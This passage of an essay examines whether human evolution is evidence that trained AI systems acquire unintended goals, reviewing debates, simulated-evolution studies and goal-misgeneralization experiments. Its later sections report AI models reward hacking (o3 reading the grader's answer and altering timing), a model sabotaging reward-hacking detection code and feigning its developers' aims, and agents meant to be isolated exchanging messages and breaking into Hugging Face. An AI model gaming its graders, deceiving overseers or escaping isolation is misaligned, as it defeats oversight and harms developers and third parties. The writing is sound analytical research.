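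Pope put the point in terms of probability in a comment under *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*, replying to a critic, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the theory that powerful optimizers generally cause sharp left turns. If the jump in human capabilities was certain under that theory and had only a 10 per cent chance otherwise, its occurrence should raise the theory's probability to about 71 per cent. If culture would have made the jump certain whether or not the theory is true, the probability should stay at 20 per cent.

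How much we should learn from the human jump therefore depends on how sure we are of the cultural explanation. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading, because animals don't pass information between generations only through genes. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools by watching their mothers. Pope answers that such channels were already full, so each generation of chimpanzees got the same head start, whereas human knowledge could keep growing. This describes the difference between humans and chimpanzees without explaining it, and the explanation might be some general feature of capable minds.

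Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, thinks Pope explains only how ideas spread, and that progress also requires people to judge which ideas are right and keep building on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models could not do this to any significant degree, because what they worked out in one conversation did not become permanent knowledge. An AI system that could do it might quickly move far beyond its training, even if it had no wasted learning to recover.

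In another argument, about goals, Pope says that each person's brain learns from scratch in its own surroundings. A hunter-gatherer and a modern city-dweller are therefore two separate training runs on different data, rather than the same brain in two environments, and it is no surprise that they behave differently. Mowshowitz's *Response* argues that this is little reassurance, because developers will also train each new system on new data with new methods. Pope replies that a system's goals could hardly come from anywhere except its training.

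He is right about what a person learns from childhood, but many of the people who started using the contraceptive pill in the 1960s had grown up without it, and the desires they already had as adults were enough to make them take it. Their case is much closer to that of a trained system encountering something new.

Since 2023, developers have trained models to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Models can also learn a task from examples in a prompt while their parameters stay fixed (in-context learning). A reader of Pope's essay asked whether long reasoning brings back the second level of learning, with gradient descent as the outer process and reasoning as the inner one. Whatever the model works out is lost at the end of the task, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

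Another reader pointed to two remaining differences. Developers can train a model on the content of its reasoning as well as on its final answer, whereas natural selection cannot copy what an animal perceived into its offspring's genes. The model also starts each task with what it has already learned about human values. Even if a model took 50,000 steps of reasoning for every reward, its ratio of inner to outer steps would still be far below Pope's 1.2 billion to one.

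But the ratio rises as models work for longer on each task, and a system that saved notes for later copies to read would have something like culture. Pope's objection was therefore more convincing for the models of 2023 than it is for systems that reason for hours and save the results.

### A target that moves

According to Premise 3, human goals differ from the criterion by which natural selection shaped us. In a 2023 post, Kaj Sotala objects that there was no single criterion. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, but is not a fixed target of selection. Selection sometimes favours pale moths and sometimes dark ones. It sometimes favours bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote, and sometimes those that save the energy of doing so. Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* likewise calls fitness "a moving target".

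The objection is partly about wording. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution is not a person and has no goals, but accepts that one can restate the argument with a loss function instead of a goal.

A commenter on Sotala's post argues that the analogy holds despite the rest of the objection. If a breeder drew "pale" or "dark" from a hat and then arranged for moths of that colour to leave more offspring, colour would be the criterion and reproduction only the means. In the wild, by contrast, moths become darker because darker ones survive and reproduce better, so survival and reproduction are a better description of what selection favours than any colour is.

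The commenter also notes that tactics change in machine learning even when the training criterion stays the same. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo may have learned a trick that beat weak opponents, then dropped it when its opponents learned to defend against it. Sotala answers that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning and could aim at winning from the start. Early animals could not aim at fitness. Human evolution therefore doesn't show what happens when developers consistently reward one goal in a system that can understand it.

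That difference limits the precedent, but it applies more to AlphaGo than to a chatbot. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then reward it for answers people like, and often for solving problems as well. These criteria can conflict, as when people prefer a flattering answer to a correct one, and in this respect a chatbot's training is more like evolution than AlphaGo's was.

In the discussion under his post, Sotala separates two versions of the argument from evolution. He accepts the weaker one, that a behaviour can continue after conditions change even though it no longer serves the purpose that produced it. The stronger one is that we should expect the behaviour to depart so far from its original purpose that it becomes unrecognisable. He thinks human history is evidence against this, because people still want children, status, company and knowledge. An ancient audience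 would understand why doctors wanted to eradicate smallpox, even if it might not follow in detail how they did it.

The commenter takes smallpox as a warning instead. Unlike blinking, which is a fixed response, curiosity, altruism and the fear of death don't prescribe any particular action. When people learned how diseases work, these old drives led to behaviour that nobody could have seen before, such as manufacturing vaccines for the whole world. An observer of early humans would have found it very hard to predict this from how they behaved.

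Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whose point of view matters. We recognise our ancestors' motives because we share them. A program that went to red things in training and still goes to red things in the new maze has not changed, but that consistency would be no comfort if a system's motive was wrong from the beginning.

Sotala offers another explanation of small families. People may have evolved to want fewer children in conditions like those of foragers and more in conditions like those of farmers. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that wealth is returning us to forager-like habits. If so, people today are responding to their conditions as their ancestors would have. But an old response can still have new effects, which is all the weaker version of the argument requires.

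### The genome's narrow channel

Natural selection can affect a brain only through genes. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make this a central part of their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A genome contains nothing that an animal learns in its lifetime, so selection has only coarse control over what the animal comes to want. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every parameter of the network that produces the behaviour. Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize works on AI, compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. They argue that we should expect surprises from that process, but that we can infer little from them about training a network directly. The objection does not dispute premise 4, only the inference from it to line 5.

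A machine learning model can be much larger than the human genome. The genome has about 3.1 billion letters, and each is one of four, so it carries at most two bits, for a total of less than 0.8 gigabytes. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 1,000 gigabytes, roughly 1,300 times as much as the genome.

These figures measure storage rather than knowledge. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compared the genome with the more than 100 trillion synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in the human neocortex, and concluded that people must learn nearly everything they know. After a reader objected, he added that 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store no information, but he still thinks his conclusion holds on very cautious assumptions.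 A model's parameter count and the size of the genome can mislead in the same way, because many parameters may be redundant and much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain.

The comparison may also pair the wrong things. Byrnes prefers to match humans and AI systems like this:

| In humans | In AI |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that sets up and runs training |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training |
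| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained model |

On this view, the human genome corresponds to a set of program files, which is usually much smaller than the genome's 0.8 gigabytes, and an adult brain corresponds to a model's trillion parameters. Evolution has no counterpart in machine learning, because engineers write the code.

A better measure might be how much feedback each process supplies. An animal's whole life gives selection one rough result, the number of surviving descendants and relatives it leaves behind. Training a language model produces an error signal for every word the model tries to predict, or ten trillion signals if it reads ten trillion words.

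The narrow channel also made it hard to build in a concept of fitness, which is one reason evolution relied on proxies. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, another reply to the book, points out that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can define inclusive fitness very well. Training can therefore connect a model's motives to ideas like human welfare. The essay admits that a model can have a concept without acting on it.

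Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to the way people learn. They argue that "you do get what you train for", since someone raised in a culture that considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. This is a fair example of how well teaching can work, but upbringing also teaches things nobody intended. A child whose parents punish every lie they discover may learn to be honest or to lie better, and for a while the parents will see the same behaviour either way.

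Fine control over parameters doesn't solve this problem. Even exact gradients could not determine which goal the program learned in the red-door maze. A larger network may also have more ways to produce the same training behaviour. The wide channel therefore removes one cause of unintended goals, the difficulty of building in a complicated criterion, but not the other, that different goals can earn the same score.

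### Developers who look and retrain

Premise 4 describes training as mindless, which is true of each step of gradient descent. But unlike evolution, training is also directed by people, who choose the data and the loss function, test the result, and start again if they dislike it.

Byrnes's 2021 essay develops this objection for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can learn and work out new things across many subjects as people do. He defines the evolution analogy by three conditions:

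- People run an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the real design work, and people do not understand what it has built.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer one.

Byrnes expects that AGI might meet any two of these conditions but not all three. Engineers who wanted to build flying machines studied birds and aerodynamics and tested designs, rather than breeding machines over many generations. People also wrote all the well-known learning algorithms. If one run of a human-like learner took months, programmers would look at each result, form a theory about what went wrong, and run small tests instead of waiting decades for a blind search to improve it.

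One commenter replied that automated searches had already discovered learning methods, including one that people had invented decades earlier. Byrnes answered that in that case the researchers had written nearly all of the algorithm and made sure the known method was among the options. The search chose one missing formula, which by his calculation took at most 104 bits, very little compared with the design of a brain.

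Byrnes conceded that the analogy with evolution would plausibly work in one case, where training produced a model that already knew a great deal and could keep extending its knowledge by itself. He considered this case unlikely, and thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had the knowledge but could not extend it indefinitely. A commenter pointed out that GPT-3 could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, a kind of learning that nobody had programmed. Models that reason at length have since moved closer to the case that Byrnes considered unlikely.

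Even if Byrnes is right about how people will build AGI, it doesn't follow that the result will be safe. He wrote that he had no idea which route would make safety easier, and that both involve very difficult problems with acquired goals.

"Selective breeding as a better analogy" is more hopeful. Breeders choose the conditions in which their animals succeed, as developers do for their models. Over thousands of years beside humans, dogs developed smaller adrenal glands than wolves, lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Boudry and Friederich used dogs to describe how people choose among finished AI systems, but this essay applies the comparison to training itself. It also cautions that a superintelligent dog might replace the people it lived with with ideal owners who played with it more.

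The AI researcher Paul Christiano also prefers the comparison with breeding. He thinks that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the current range of human abilities. He expects that the method could eventually break down, but only very far beyond that range. This is a guess, since nobody has run the experiment, but it shows how much the conclusion can change when someone is watching and selecting on purpose.

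Barnett and colleagues add that developers learn from experience. Between GPT-1 and GPT-5, OpenAI released models and fixed the problems it saw in later versions, and the models became far more controllable. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that such practice happens only while AI systems are too weak to resist correction, and that a method must then work the first time on a system that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that the boundary between the weak systems and the dangerous ones will be so sharp. No one could easily shut down Microsoft, they note, yet it is too weak to take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in the same middle range, where people can still observe problems and correct them.

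A commenter on *Sharp Left Turn discourse* similarly argued that developers gain experience with each generation of models and can add whatever is missing to the next. Byrnes paraphrased this, uncharitably by his own admission, as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet. Past corrections are good evidence about systems much like the ones people corrected, but weaker evidence about a system that can do something new, and weaker still if it can tell when people are testing it.

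Gyges thinks the book's confidence that an AI system's preferences will not match ours comes from counting all possible minds, as if developers drew one at random. Creationists make the same mistake when they calculate the odds that a protein assembled itself by chance. There are about 10³⁰ possible strings of 100 binary digits, but someone who can test one digit at a time and keep the improvements needs at most 100 tests to find the correct string. Developers also narrow their search by starting from human data and from systems they have already studied.

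This is a good objection to any estimate based only on the number of possible minds. But the search finds the string quickly because each correct digit raises the score, and when two goals earn the same score, the score can't guide the search towards either one. The developers then need a test on which the two goals lead to different behaviour, and whether they can devise one depends on how well they understand the system.

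Byrnes later replaced evolution with a story about an intelligent designer called Ev, who gives humans their innate drives and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years, without foreseeing the world they will build. Because Ev is intelligent, the story doesn't depend on the word "mindless" in premise 4, yet people still end up wanting things other than what she intended. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* concludes that the danger depends on how closely someone supervises the learning. Oversight therefore distinguishes training from evolution as long as developers keep it up, but having intelligent people set up the training is not enough.

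### Whether evolution succeeded

Jacob Cannell disputes premise 3 from the other direction, arguing in a 2023 post that human evolution is an example of success. Fitness can be measured by the number of copies of human genes, and by that measure our species has done extraordinarily well. There are about 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Evolution produced a powerful new optimizer, the human brain, which did not ruin the species. Archaeologists could have found the remains of species that became too clever to reproduce, but they have not.

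Soares had already argued in 2022 that humans do not aim at fitness. Suppose someone offers to kill you and use your atoms to make a being that does nothing but spread your genes as widely as possible. If fitness were your goal, you would think this an excellent offer. Soares also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved from DNA to silicon. He accepts that people want children and care about them deeply, but argues that this care is not about genes.

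The two of them measure different things:

| Question | Answer for humans so far |
|---|---|
| Has the species made many copies of its genes? | Yes, far more than any other ape |
| Do individuals want descendants? | Many do, among other things |
| Do individuals try to have as many descendants as possible? | Very few do |

Cannell's evidence answers the first question, and Soares's thought experiments concern the third. Premise 3 is about goals, so a large population does not refute it, just as a company's record profits do not show that most of its staff work for the shareholders rather than for their wages.

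Cannell also argues about goals. He writes that a Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin was explicitly aiming at fitness, as far as anyone could without the modern concept. He considers it irrelevant that some individuals want something else, because evolution works by trying many imperfect variants. Byrnes replies that human goals could match fitness much worse or much better than they do. It could be that nobody cared about having children at all, or that men spent their life savings to donate sperm.

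Future events could also change Cannell's verdict. If women average 1.5 children, when about 2.1 would keep the population steady, the population falls to roughly 3.5 per cent of its starting size in ten generations. Byrnes suggests that people might one day copy their minds into computers and stop using DNA. Human history so far fits a criterion that counts only physical DNA as well as it fits one that also counts DNA in simulations, but that future would be a failure under the first and a success under the second. Cannell reasonably answers that none of this has happened and that predictions of failure are not evidence of failure, but this also limits his own case to the record so far. He also acknowledges an observation selection effect, like the one that Shulman and Bostrom described.

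Soares thinks a partial match between goal and criterion would not be good enough for AI. A small difference may not matter while a system has few options, but it can matter enormously once the system can remake the world to suit itself. Someone asked Cannell to imagine a single superintelligent AI that cared about human welfare only as much as a randomly chosen human cares about having as many descendants as possible. He compared this to one medieval person taking over the world by magic, and gave a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the resulting world would still do reasonably well by the standard of fitness. He regards the remaining 10 to 50 per cent as a high risk of disaster.

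Cannell is more optimistic because he expects many AI systems to share power, each at least slightly favourable to humans, so that their other aims will tend to cancel out. Human populations have some of this protection because people differ. But averaging cancels only the aims that vary between systems. Developers often run a very large number of copies of one model, and if that model has acquired the wrong goal, every copy will share it.

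## Evidence on the goals that selected and trained systems acquire

Nobody can rerun human evolution with a different selection criterion to see which desires would result. Computer experiments are far simpler, but researchers can repeat them and know exactly what they selected or trained for. Some evolve simulated creatures that learn during their lifetimes, as animals do. Others train a neural network by gradient descent, then change its environment to find out what it has learned to pursue.

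### Why an evolved learner needs something to aim at

In 1896 James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could guide evolution even though parents do not pass on what they have learned. Hinton and Nowlan (1987) tested this in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, using a problem that was almost impossible for selection alone. Each simulated organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections, which could be wired in 2²⁰ (about a million) ways, and it gained extra fitness only if all 20 were right.

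One gene controlled each connection. It could make the connection, leave it out, or install a switch that the organism set for itself. Organisms tried random switch settings throughout their lives and stopped if they found the right network. An organism with 17 correct genes and three wrong ones will never succeed. If those three genes install switches instead, each attempt has a one in eight chance of success, so a few dozen attempts will almost certainly be enough.

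Learning lets selection favour organisms that are close to the answer. Using a version of Holland's genetic algorithm, Hinton and Nowlan found that populations that could learn solved the problem in far fewer than a million organisms, while populations without learning never solved it. Some switches were still set by learning rather than by genes, because an organism with only a few switches left to learn would find the right settings quickly.

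An organism also has to know when to stop searching. Hinton and Nowlan acknowledge in a footnote that they assumed it could recognise the right network. Batali and Grundy (1996) object in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that the experimenters did this evaluation, which in nature would have had to evolve. The simulation explains why selection might favour learners, but not what those learners would pursue.

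Batali and Grundy argue that an animal that learns must inherit at least one way of judging whether its actions are going well, such as pleasure and pain. It might learn other ways of judging, but something would have to guide that learning too, and without an inherited standard the regress would be infinite.

In *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, Ackley and Littman (1992) simulated agents that evolved the standard they learned from. Each agent inherited two neural networks. One selected the agent's actions, and the other scored the results to train the first. Natural selection was the only outside feedback. Populations that combined learning and evolution survived to the end of the simulation more often than those with either alone.

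Batali and Grundy point out that these agents had an easy task. The judging network received signals for the agent's health and energy, the two quantities that determined which agents died and which reproduced. Human ancestors had no signal that measured their inclusive fitness.

In Batali and Grundy's simulations, the agents received no information about which features of the world affected their fitness. Some populations still evolved fairly accurate inherited standards for judging the effects of their actions. The standards were also systematically distorted as measures of fitness, and these distortions often made the agents' behaviour more adaptive, for example by making important features of the world easier to learn.

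A badly chosen standard can have the opposite effect. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) studied agents that decided when to mate. When the researchers rewarded them for energy, the agents learned to stop mating. Adding a separate reward for mating solved the problem. As in the contraception example, successful learners stopped reproducing, but here the researchers had chosen the reward, so the study doesn't show that selection would have produced such a poor proxy.

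### The best reward for a limited learner

If selection can determine what a learner finds rewarding, fitness itself seems the obvious reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* by trying thousands of reward functions on the same learner and measuring the fitness each one produced.

In one of their environments, food is in one corner of a grid and water in another. Fitness goes up by one for each step the agent isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because agents penalized too heavily drank so much that they did not eat often enough.

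The following year, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues added an environment in which the difference was much larger. A simulated bird lives on a grid of nine squares forming three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, another appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can see a worm only when they are on the same square. Its fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

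The bird builds a statistical model of the grid from experience and chooses the plan that the model predicts will bring the most reward. The model is flawed because it ignores where the bird has just been. After eating a worm in one place, the bird keeps expecting food there, even though the food is now somewhere else.

The researchers searched over two kinds of reward, one for eating and one for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* was the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square and in the same condition. Repeating an action after one step earned nothing, and repeating it after ten steps earned 0.9.

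| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the bird moves at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only, which is the same as fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best combination found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that pursued fitness directly got stuck and did much worse than one that moved at random. The most successful bird cared mostly about doing things it had not done recently, so it visited the corridors in turn and ate the worms it found.

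The search included fitness among its candidate rewards, so the best reward could not have done worse than fitness. The experiment shows how large the gap can be and why it exists. Singh and colleagues explain that rewards of this kind make up for the learner's limitations. The bird's limitation was a faulty model. In another of their experiments, where agents had to open boxes to get food, the limitation was a lifetime too short to learn the best behaviour. They also quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue that an agent with a full understanding of the world would do best to care only about how many descendants it had.

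These results support Yudkowsky's explanation of human desires, which is that early brains were too simple to work towards a distant goal. They give less reason to expect proxies in a very capable AI system, because the advantage of a proxy shrinks as the learner improves. But a system that acquired a proxy early in training might keep it after becoming capable enough to do without it, much as humans kept their proxies when they began to plan.

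A proxy that works in one environment may fail in another. If worms started to appear only in the top corridor, the bird would keep leaving it to visit the other two. We can predict this because we can read the bird's reward function, a line of code that its planner maximizes. This is the main advantage of these experiments over studies of animals or trained networks. But the researchers built the agents to pursue a reward and asked which reward was best, so we can't infer from the results whether selection would produce agents with goals.

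The researchers also tested a set of possible rewards instead of evolving them, and they chose the features that a reward could depend on. The bird could end up liking novelty because novelty was one of two options. The set-up could not have produced an unexpected preference like the human love of ice cream. The experiments also have an outer search that sets rewards for an inner learner, so the two-level objection applies to them as it does to human evolution.

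### Trained agents that pursued a proxy

Experiments on gradient descent can avoid that objection. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play simple video games. The networks did no learning of their own while they played, and training adjusted their parameters directly.

The best-known experiment uses the game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns 10 points and is the only source of reward. The program generates widely varied levels, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. For the test, the researchers put it in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

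Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its abilities on the new levels but used them to go somewhere other than the intended goal, whereas an agent that falls into the first pit has failed to carry its abilities over.

The agent's score alone could hide the failure. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin on the right still got it in 59.13 per cent of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent would run into the coin by accident, got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at not getting killed or stuck.

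In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, a setup very close to the imaginary maze with red doors. The agent usually chose colour over shape, going to the yellow gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the developers wanted, which the reward did not specify.

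In both of these games, the proxy and the criterion matched perfectly during training. In a third game, the match was imperfect. The agent needed keys to open chests, but only opening a chest earned a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth picking up. When test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. Similarly, people's taste for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce and persists now that it is plentiful.

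The agents therefore did what premise 3 attributes to humans, but without a genome or an inner learner. This weakens one reply to the argument from evolution, which is that such differences arise only because selection had so little control over what brains learned. Gradient descent adjusted all of these networks' weights directly, but going to the coin and going to the right-hand wall earned the same reward in the training levels.

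The experiments are also good evidence for the critics who stress that developers can check how a system behaves and retrain it. Misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. Both remedies were easy to apply, but they depended on knowing which coincidence to break up. The CoinRun researchers had created the coincidence themselves, whereas developers who train a model on a large part of the internet do not have a list of everything that happens to go together in it.

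Langosco and colleagues set out to produce this failure, so their results cannot show how common it is. They say it requires training varied enough to teach real skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. They consider both conditions easy to meet but not sufficient, because the outcome also depends on what the network learns easily. They suggest that learned proxies will tend to be simpler than the intended goal, or to yield reward more often.

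### Whether these agents have goals

Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by how an agent behaves. They compare two explanations of what it does in the test. One is that the agent is trying to maximize some reward. The other is that it is what they call a device, which follows a fixed policy that nobody optimized for anything. They count the behaviour as goal misgeneralization if the first explanation makes it more probable than the second does and the agent still gets little of the intended reward.

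The researchers calculated these probabilities only for a small grid world, because the calculation is not practical for large networks. For the video games, they relied on finding a plausible proxy, and they admit that other goals could explain the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right, although further experiments favoured moving right.

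If so, the agent may not have a goal at all. "Move right and jump over things" is a rule for acting, and an agent can follow it without representing any outcome. A better test is to change the circumstances and see whether the agent reaches the same result another way. The studies of digital organisms mostly did not try this, but one of the maze experiments came close. The agent had trained with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, and it went to that corner in new mazes after the researchers had moved the cheese. It could reach the corner by the different route each maze required, and in that sense it aimed at a place, but the experiment doesn't show how the network represented that place.

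The CoinRun network was also less unified than the word "goal" suggests. Langosco and colleagues found that its two components had learned different proxies. The actor, which chose the moves, had learned a direction, while the critic, which estimated how much reward was coming, had learned a location.

### Language models and their graders

A language model's training data includes text about software tests, examinations and machine learning, so the model can infer that it is being graded and perhaps how. This allows a kind of behaviour that the coin experiments could not produce, because a video-game agent has no information about being in training.

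Developers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way they did not intend. Evolved programs did this too, like the one that deleted the file of correct answers, but they had no concept of a test. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked OpenAI's model o3 to make a program run faster (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). Instead, o3 found the correct answer that the grading software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no every time, so ignorance of the user's wishes cannot explain the result.

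In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) examined what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. Most of them work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They first told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the test program quit early with a signal that means success.

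The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had malicious aims, reasoned about harmful goals of its own, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when using tools to carry out longer tasks.

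One remedy in the study, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, is especially relevant to the argument from evolution. The model went on cheating, but most of the other misbehaviour did not develop. The tasks, the reward and the tricks that earned it were the same with or without the instruction, but the instruction changed what the model learned about how to behave elsewhere. This is strong evidence that a selection criterion does not determine what a system acquires, and it comes from a trained language model rather than a toy example with two parameters. Natural selection has no way to give an animal such an instruction.

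The experiment cannot show how often ordinary training has such effects, because the researchers had taught the model about the tricks and picked tasks where the tricks worked. It also doesn't show that a stable aim caused the model's various kinds of misbehaviour. The model may instead have learned to act like a character who cheats, since its training texts would often describe such a character as dishonest in other ways too.

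In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities, not running an experiment on reward hacking, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report in August, and METR published an independent investigation. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

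This interpretation is based on records examined after the event, and no comparison group faced the same tasks without a scorer. Because the agents exchanged messages, 700 of them joining in is much weaker evidence than 700 independent decisions would be. The agents' interest in the scorer could also have several explanations. An agent might want a high score for its own sake, or it might have learned that finding out how a task is graded is a good first step in doing it.

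### Pursuing a proxy and pursuing the score

The CoinRun agent ignored what its training had rewarded, whereas a model that tampers with its tests pursues what training rewards and ignores what the developers wanted the reward to measure. To illustrate the difference, suppose a bug in CoinRun gives the player 10 points for standing in the left-hand corner, and the agent has discovered it.

| What the agent pursues | The coin is in the middle of the level | The left-hand corner also gives points |
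|---|---|---|
| The coin | Takes the coin | Ignores the corner |
| The right-hand end | Runs past the coin | Ignores the corner |
| The score | Takes the coin | Goes to the corner |

Moving the coin exposes an agent that pursues the right-hand end of the level, but an agent that pursues the score still passes the test. It fails only when it knows of an easier way to get points. Developers who had guarded against the failure in the CoinRun experiment could therefore still miss the pursuit of the score. More varied training might even favour it, because the score is the one thing that tracks reward in every level.

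Humans belong in the second row, since most ignore inclusive fitness even when they understand it. They could hardly be in the third row, because natural selection has no scorer separate from survival and reproduction. A man who donated sperm as often as possible would be pursuing fitness, but he could succeed only by having descendants, not by altering a record of how many he had. Genetic algorithms and AI training do have a separate scorer. It is software, so it can contain errors, and a capable system may be able to access it.

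Human ancestors also had no concept of fitness, whereas a language model can learn about its grader from what it reads and from its tasks. Hubinger and colleagues raised this possibility in 2019. The bird experiments suggest that a learner that understands its situation has less need of a proxy, which may be a further reason for the difference.

This affects the conclusion of the argument from evolution, because a system that pursued its score would have acquired almost exactly the training criterion as its goal. The developers would still be disappointed, because the criterion was only a stand-in for what they wanted. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of outer alignment, whereas the human precedent illustrates a failure of inner alignment. Someone who relied on that precedent alone would expect an AI system to be indifferent to its score and might not think to protect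 the scorer.

It is hard to tell which of the two a language model is doing. Training rewards it for passing tests, so "make the tests pass" could be a proxy that it learned, much as the other agent learned an attachment to keys. Such a model would tamper with a test even if it knew that no reward depended on the result, whereas a model that pursued reward would not. Researchers could try to separate the two by telling a model that the tests no longer count, but it might not believe them. A model that had learned to please its graders might also behave well because it suspected that they were really testing how it responded to being told this.

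A model's written reasoning can help, and METR used the agents' reasoning in its investigation. But a model may give reasons that did not produce its behaviour, or leave out some that did. There may also be no single goal to find. The CoinRun network's actor and critic had learned different things, and the model at Anthropic behaved well in conversation but badly when using tools.
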